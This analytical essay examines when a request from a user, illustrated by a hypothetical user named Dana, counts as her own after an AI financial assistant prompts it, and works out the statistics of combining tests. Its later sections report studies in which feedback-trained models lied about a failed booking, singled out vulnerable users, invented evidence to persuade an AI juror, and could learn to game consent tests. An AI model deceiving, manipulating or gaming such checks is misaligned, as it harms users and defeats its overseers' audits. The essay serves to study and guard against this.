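The strongest argument for this approach is that it puts the burden on the people who can change the assistant. Dana doesn't have to explain herself, and an auditor can examine the record without influencing her. The auditor may also notice things she would miss. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which emotional appeals from AI companions kept users talking longer when they tried to say goodbye. A user might take such an appeal for affection, but an auditor can see when it appeared and how often.

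The test needs a standard of acceptable conduct. Franklin and colleagues discuss several, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also describe "sludge", which includes making an action needlessly slow or complicated to serve the designer's interests. If Dana could accept the locked account with one tap but had to go through four screens to decline, an auditor could object without knowing what she wanted.

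Other standards would not cover Dana's case. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quote prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm, but an assistant could manufacture Dana's permission openly and without harming her. Ashton and Franklin argue that manipulation need not be hidden, since people can be manipulated even when they know about an influence and how it works, so telling Dana about the nightly reminders would not necessarily make them acceptable.

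The transcript can answer some questions about conduct better than others.

| Question | What the transcript can show | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant deceive Dana? | Its claim that the account pays 8% | The real terms, and the information the assistant had |
| Did it hide an interest? | Whether it mentioned a commission | The operator's contract with the bank |
| Did it repeat a declined suggestion? | Its proposals and her refusals | Records from her other apps and devices |
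| Did its developer train it to obtain agreement? | Very little | Training records, or tests across many conversations |

An omission is harder to detect than a lie. An auditor who reads only the transcript, and can't see which records the assistant had read, won't know that it had just seen Dana's overdraft or that it knew about the repair bill she struggled to pay in March. A pattern of omission may also be visible only across thousands of conversations, as when an assistant only ever mentions accounts that lock up money.

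Training is the hardest part to judge, because an assistant rewarded for getting users to agree can write the same polite sentence as one that was not. Carroll and colleagues define training as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best would make a person's preferences develop differently than they would have with an inactive system. To apply this definition, an auditor needs to know what the developer rewarded and how users respond to the assistant.

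Rewarding an assistant only for the user's next response can still favour quick tricks such as clickbait, so learning that a developer did this isn't enough to rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues explain that a longer horizon lets an assistant learn to persuade users more gradually, though it can also expose the costs of influence. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

### When an honest assistant gets an unwanted yes

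If an assistant behaves perfectly, the request it prompts will pass a test of the assistant's conduct, but the user may still disown that request. Suppose the assistant describes four plans accurately at a reasonable hour, explains that its operator earns nothing from any of them, and recommends the locked account once. Dana agrees because she tends to go along with anyone who sounds organised. Two weeks later she says, "I don't know why I said yes. I never wanted that."

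A defender of the test can reply that nobody has wronged Dana. Adults sometimes follow honest advice and later feel that the decision wasn't really theirs, and we don't usually blame the adviser. If the assistant refused to act because it suspected Dana of being too agreeable, it would treat her less like an adult than a good human adviser would.

This reply is convincing about blame but less so about permission. A bank clerk who accepts a well-forged cheque in good faith may have done nothing wrong, but the customer still hasn't authorised the payment. Dana's case is less clear because she did say yes, but there too an assistant can behave well and still lack the permission it thinks it has. If the account is locked, she bears the cost of the assistant's honest mistake unless the operator lets her cancel without a penalty.

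## Where the tests disagree and how they can be combined

A test of the assistant's conduct can give a different answer from a test of Dana's wishes, and the four tests of her request also disagree with one another.

The table applies all five tests to six versions of her request for the locked account. In each version, the assistant suggests the account before she asks for it. The counterfactual results compare this suggestion with the assistant saying nothing. The conduct results do not take into account how the developer trained the assistant.

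| Version of Dana's case | Counterfactual | Reflective endorsement | Alternatives | Independent reasons | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice she had never considered | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A lie about something she already wanted | Pass | Split | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A wish she resisted and is now glad of | Fail | Split | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A settled habit she can't explain | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
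| Fluent reasons copied from the assistant | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indifference | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Pass |

In the case where the assistant gives good advice, it describes four plans accurately and Dana thinks about them for a week. She didn't know that fixed-term accounts existed, so she would not have asked for one without the suggestion. But she made her request after seeing the other plans, and she stands by it. Her reason is her brother's borrowing, which the assistant never mentioned.

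In the version with the lie, Dana had already decided to open a fixed-term account when the assistant told her it pays 8%. She would have asked anyway, she had her reasons before the conversation, and she would prefer the account to the other plans even at the true rate of 2%. Reflective endorsement gives a split result because she would stand by the request but not by how the assistant obtained it.

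In the case where Dana resisted, she turned the account down three times in six months, and the assistant kept raising it. She now wants the account, has seen the alternatives and rejected them, and can say in her own words why it suits her. She would never have asked for it without the reminders, and the assistant should have stopped after her first refusal. Her present approval counts in favour of the request being her own, but on Christman's conditions her earlier resistance counts against it.

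Dana has locked up her spare money every January for ten years. This January, the assistant happens to mention it before she does. She is content with the habit and prefers it to the other plans, but when the assistant asks why, she can say only that she has always done it.

In the version of the case where Dana gives fluent reasons, she says the plan will prevent late fees, save her time and build up her savings. All three reasons come from the assistant's message, which was accurate but described only one plan, and she would not have made the request without it. She approves of the request on reflection because these are the reasons she considers. But they support the three-month trial equally well, and she switches to the trial when she sees it. The assistant's conduct passes only because the standard used here doesn't count omissions.

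Indifferent Dana doesn't mind where the money goes. She would not have raised the subject and has no reasons to give. But she has no objection, which on Frankfurt's later view is enough to make the request her own. If the assistant shows her a list, she picks whatever comes first, so the result depends on the order.

No version gets the same result from all five tests. Reflective endorsement doesn't reject any of them outright, so by itself it would do little to restrain an assistant that is good at getting people to like its suggestions.

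### What evidence can settle

The tests give different results for good advice partly because they differ on whether a wish's origin matters more than Dana's present attitude to it. An operator can gather evidence that helps with this by withholding the suggestion from some users, and by stopping the reminders for three months to see whether the users who gave in still want the account. If most of them lose interest, their approval depended on the reminders.

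Suppose Dana's wish lasts, fits everything else she values and would never have existed without the assistant. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the wish is hers, because the answer depends on their values. But an override rule gives a reason to weigh origin heavily, since the assistant could have supplied even a lasting wish.

In the case where Dana resisted at first and later agreed, we must also decide which answer has authority. Researchers could find out what she knew each time she answered, how often people like her change their minds back, and whether accurate information or mere repetition changed her mind. If she learned only that saying no is tiring, her later yes deserves little weight. If she was well informed both times and came to care about different things, no further measurement will settle which answer should count.

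None of the eight definitions that Carroll and colleagues compared resolves this. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count when preferences change.

The tests also protect different things. The counterfactual and independent-reasons tests protect authorship by checking whether the wish or the thinking behind it came from Dana. The conduct test protects accountability by identifying what the assistant did wrong. The alternatives test also protects her welfare, since it may stop her from overlooking a better plan. Reflective endorsement is meant to protect authorship, but an operator that measures it by regret will partly measure welfare, because people regret decisions that turn out badly.

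A trial could show how much each test reduces regret, financial losses or deception. Suppose one test halves the number of users who lose money but also rejects a fifth of the requests that users had planned for years. The trial can measure both effects, but somebody still has to decide how many rejected plans are acceptable for each loss avoided.

Sharma and colleagues give authorship considerable weight. They argue that each person must discover her own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her, even when the aim is to help her. They make an exception for users in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

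### Requiring two passes or accepting one

An assistant could use two tests, since one might catch the other's mistakes. Suppose 100 users ask for a locked account after the assistant suggests it, and 60 of these requests are the users' own. Each test passes 48 of those 60 requests and 12 of the other 40.

If the tests make their errors independently, a request that is the user's own passes both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and any other request does so with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probabilities of passing at least one test are 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, respectively. The table also includes a rule that requires passing at least three of four such tests.

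| Rule | Users' own requests passed (of 60) | Other requests passed (of 40) | Share of passes that are the users' own |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One test | 48.0 | 12.0 | 80% |
| Both of two | 38.4 | 3.6 | 91% |
| Either of two | 57.6 | 20.4 | 74% |
| Three of four | 49.2 | 3.3 | 94% |

Requiring a request to pass both tests cuts the false passes (requests that pass but aren't the user's own) from 12 to about 4, but raises the false fails from 12 to about 22. Accepting a request that passes either test cuts the false fails to about 2, but raises the false passes to about 20.

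Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call the two rules "believe the negative" and "believe the positive". They also describe doing tests in sequence, which can spare the patient some of them. If Dana's assistant requires two passes, it can check her old messages first and question her only if the request passes that check. But a request that the first test wrongly rejects never reaches the second.

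### When one suggestion affects both answers

These figures all depend on the tests' errors being independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics. The assumption is unlikely to hold for Dana, because a single suggestion can affect her answers to several tests. After a year of praise for thrift, she may approve of the locked account, choose it from a fair list and give thrift as her reason, passing three tests because of one influence.

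Suppose that, of the 40 requests that aren't the users' own, 10 come from people whom the assistant has influenced so thoroughly that they pass any test based on their answers. The other 30 each have a 1 in 15 chance of passing a given test. On average, each test still passes 12 of the 40, so an operator that studied the tests separately would see no change. But requiring both now passes

10 + 30 × (1/15)² ≈ 10.1

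of them, instead of 3.6. A third or fourth test would remove hardly any more.

The general formula adds a covariance, which measures how much two results tend to occur together. The formula appears in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a paper on testing sheep for the disease paratuberculosis. Here, a request that isn't the user's own has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.163 ≈ 0.253 of passing both tests, and most of that comes from the covariance.

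If errors remain independent on the 60 requests that are the users' own, 79% of the requests that pass both tests are the users' own, slightly below the 80% for one test. The operator also rejects about ten more of the users' own requests than with one test.

One test can also affect the next. If Dana sees the list of plans before the assistant asks for her reasons, she may take a reason from the list. If she gives her reasons first, she may choose the locked account again to be consistent with them.

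Combining tests helps when the same influence can't affect all of them. A year of praise can change Dana's answers, but not a message she sent her brother before she installed the assistant. Suppose a check of such messages passes 30% of the 40 requests, regardless of how strongly the assistant influenced the user. Requiring requests to pass both this check and one question then brings the false passes back to 3.6.

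A more basic problem is that the example assumes we know which 60 requests are the users' own, which is what the tests disagree about. Doctors can often check a quick test against a more reliable one, such as a biopsy, but there is no equivalent for Dana's request. Two of the six versions in the table are her own if the counterfactual test is the standard, but all six are if the standard is whether she now stands by the request.

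Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without a reliable standard by inferring the truth from the pattern of results. That makes sense for the sheep tests, which are all meant to detect the same infection. The tests of Dana's request may measure different things, and if one influence makes her pass all of them, they will look accurate because they agree. An operator therefore has to decide what it means by "the user's own" before it can say how often any test is wrong.

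### How sure the assistant needs to be

A false pass lets the assistant act on permission it may have created itself, while a false fail is paternalistic because the assistant withholds something Dana really wants. Which mistake is worse depends on the action.

Let *p* be the probability that the request is Dana's own, *H* the harm of acting if it isn't, and *B* the loss from not acting if it is. Acting is the better choice if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

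*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The table uses invented values to show how much this threshold can vary.

| Action | *H* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay a $12 bill on the due date | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Lock up savings for a year, with two weeks to cancel | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Lock up savings for a year, with no way to cancel | 9 | 1 | 90% |

If 60% of prompted requests are the users' own, the assistant can pay the bill without any test. Requiring a pass on one test raises the figure to 80%, which is enough for the account that Dana can cancel but not for the one that locks up the money irreversibly. Requiring passes on both tests gives 91% if their errors are independent, but only 79% with the shared influence in the example, so the assistant should not lock up the money just because the request passes both.

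The values of *H* and *B* also depend on what we want to protect. If the account turns out to be good for Dana, someone who cares only about her welfare may think that *H* is zero, while someone who cares about authorship will still count some harm.

The charge of paternalism is stronger when the assistant is Dana's only practical way to use her bank than when she can easily open the account herself, because in the second case the assistant is only declining to do it for her. Many people also want to hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that in the conversations where Claude might have distorted users' value judgements, almost all users had asked for its verdict. The researchers accept that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations may partly reflect a robust wish to defer. An assistant that treated all deference as suspect would often frustrate people who knew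 what they were doing.

But an operator may profit when its assistant talks users into giving permission, and one persuasive message can work on thousands of them. An operator seldom profits from excessive caution, so it has more reason to correct that mistake on its own. For actions that are hard to reverse, this favours a high threshold for treating a request as the user's own and an easy way for Dana to act without the assistant.

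### What should follow a failed test

A failed test is weak evidence that a request isn't the user's own. In the example, 40 of the 100 requests fail a given test, and 12 of those 40 (30%) are the users' own. A 30% chance that the request is the user's own would still be enough for the assistant to pay a $12 bill. When 30% isn't enough, the assistant can ask again later, offer a reversible trial, refer Dana to someone else or refuse.

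Asking again makes sense if something temporary affected the result, such as exhaustion on the evening of an overdraft. But if the assistant keeps asking, a single pass is enough for the request to be accepted. If a request that isn't the user's own has a 30% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The assistant should therefore ask at most once more, or wait for Dana to raise the subject.

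A trial suits the version of the case in which Dana has just received good advice. For three months, the assistant could move her spare money into an account she can withdraw from, and she would learn how often she needs it. The trial should end unless she renews it. If the trial turned into the locked account automatically, the assistant would be treating her failure to object as permission. Other requests also have reversible versions. For example, an assistant that has drafted an angry message to a user's former partner can save it until morning.

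Referral helps when Dana needs a view that the assistant hasn't shaped, perhaps from a debt adviser who earns nothing from her choice. But some users have nobody suitable to ask. Sharma and colleagues estimated that in about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. A referral for these users has to name a service they can reach.

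Refusal is appropriate when the action is serious and irreversible and no milder response would be enough. The assistant should say why it is refusing and tell Dana how she can open the account herself. When Dana is indifferent, the assistant can leave the money where it is, since she loses little if she really doesn't mind.

### Assistants that learn to pass the tests

The discussion so far has assumed that the assistant's behaviour stays the same while the tests check its users. If a developer rewards the assistant whenever a request passes, training will reinforce any behaviour that produces passes, whether or not the requests are the users' own.

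An assistant could game each test in a different way. To pass an independent-reasons test, it could ask Dana whether she ever lends money she needs, and let her supply the reason it had in mind. To pass an alternatives test, it could learn which accurate descriptions make the other plans sound dull. If a counterfactual test only considers what happens from the proposal onward, the assistant could pass by making her want the account before proposing it. All of this could happen without the developer intending it.

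Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how such behaviour can arise. They trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users tended to give negative feedback when it mentioned the error.

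The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. An operator that punished lies about interest rates might similarly get an assistant that never lies but has learned which evening to choose.

Auditing conduct by sampling can miss harm that affects only a few users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. The models also tended to justify their harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so an assistant's explanation of its own conduct may not help the auditor.

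Later work suggests that AI models may behave worse towards users who are hard to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so another AI model could check the prosecutor's claims against it and count those that were made up.

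When a juror started at a 10% belief in guilt, training raised the average shift one small model produced in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points, and the model's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, it invented evidence in nearly every trial with this stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward didn't depend on whether a method was honest.

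The juror was an AI model, so the numbers may not apply to people. But an assistant rewarded for passes would be in a position like the prosecutor's, and a user whose requests keep failing would resemble the stubborn juror. The best remedy Wei and colleagues found combined guidance on acceptable persuasion, training on honest examples and penalties for dishonest strategies. Teaching the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably help by itself.

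Training of this kind can make a test worthless without lowering its pass rate. Suppose the assistant learns to get through the test 80% of the requests that aren't the users' own, up from 30%. Out of 100 requests, the test then passes 48 of the 60 that are the users' own and 32 of the 40 that aren't. The users' own requests make up 60% of the passes, the same as their share of all the requests before testing. An operator watching only the pass rate would see it rise from 60% to 80% and might think the assistant had become more respectful of its users.

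### Who else could run the test

A separate AI model could run the test, so that the assistant doesn't judge its own work, but that model may still favor responses that only sound respectful. When Sharma and colleagues used a model to classify responses as disempowering or not, it sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best".

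A panel of checkers adds less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that decide which of two responses is better. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 were therefore worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate individually, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

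A checker from another company may still share the assistant's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to use one, since it found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one benchmark, although the three leading models from different companies still had the most accurate majority vote.

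Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes. That is possible for narrow questions, such as whether the assistant mentioned the penalty for early withdrawal or whether Dana had already turned the account down. To do the same for whether her request is her own, people would first have to agree on the right answers. AI checkers are therefore better suited to establishing the facts, with a person deciding difficult, high-stakes cases.

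That person could work for a consumer organisation or an independent auditor. The developer should also keep the results out of the assistant's training. Hiding the checker's verdict isn't enough, because a transfer goes through only if the request passes, so rewarding the assistant for completed transfers also rewards it for passing the check.
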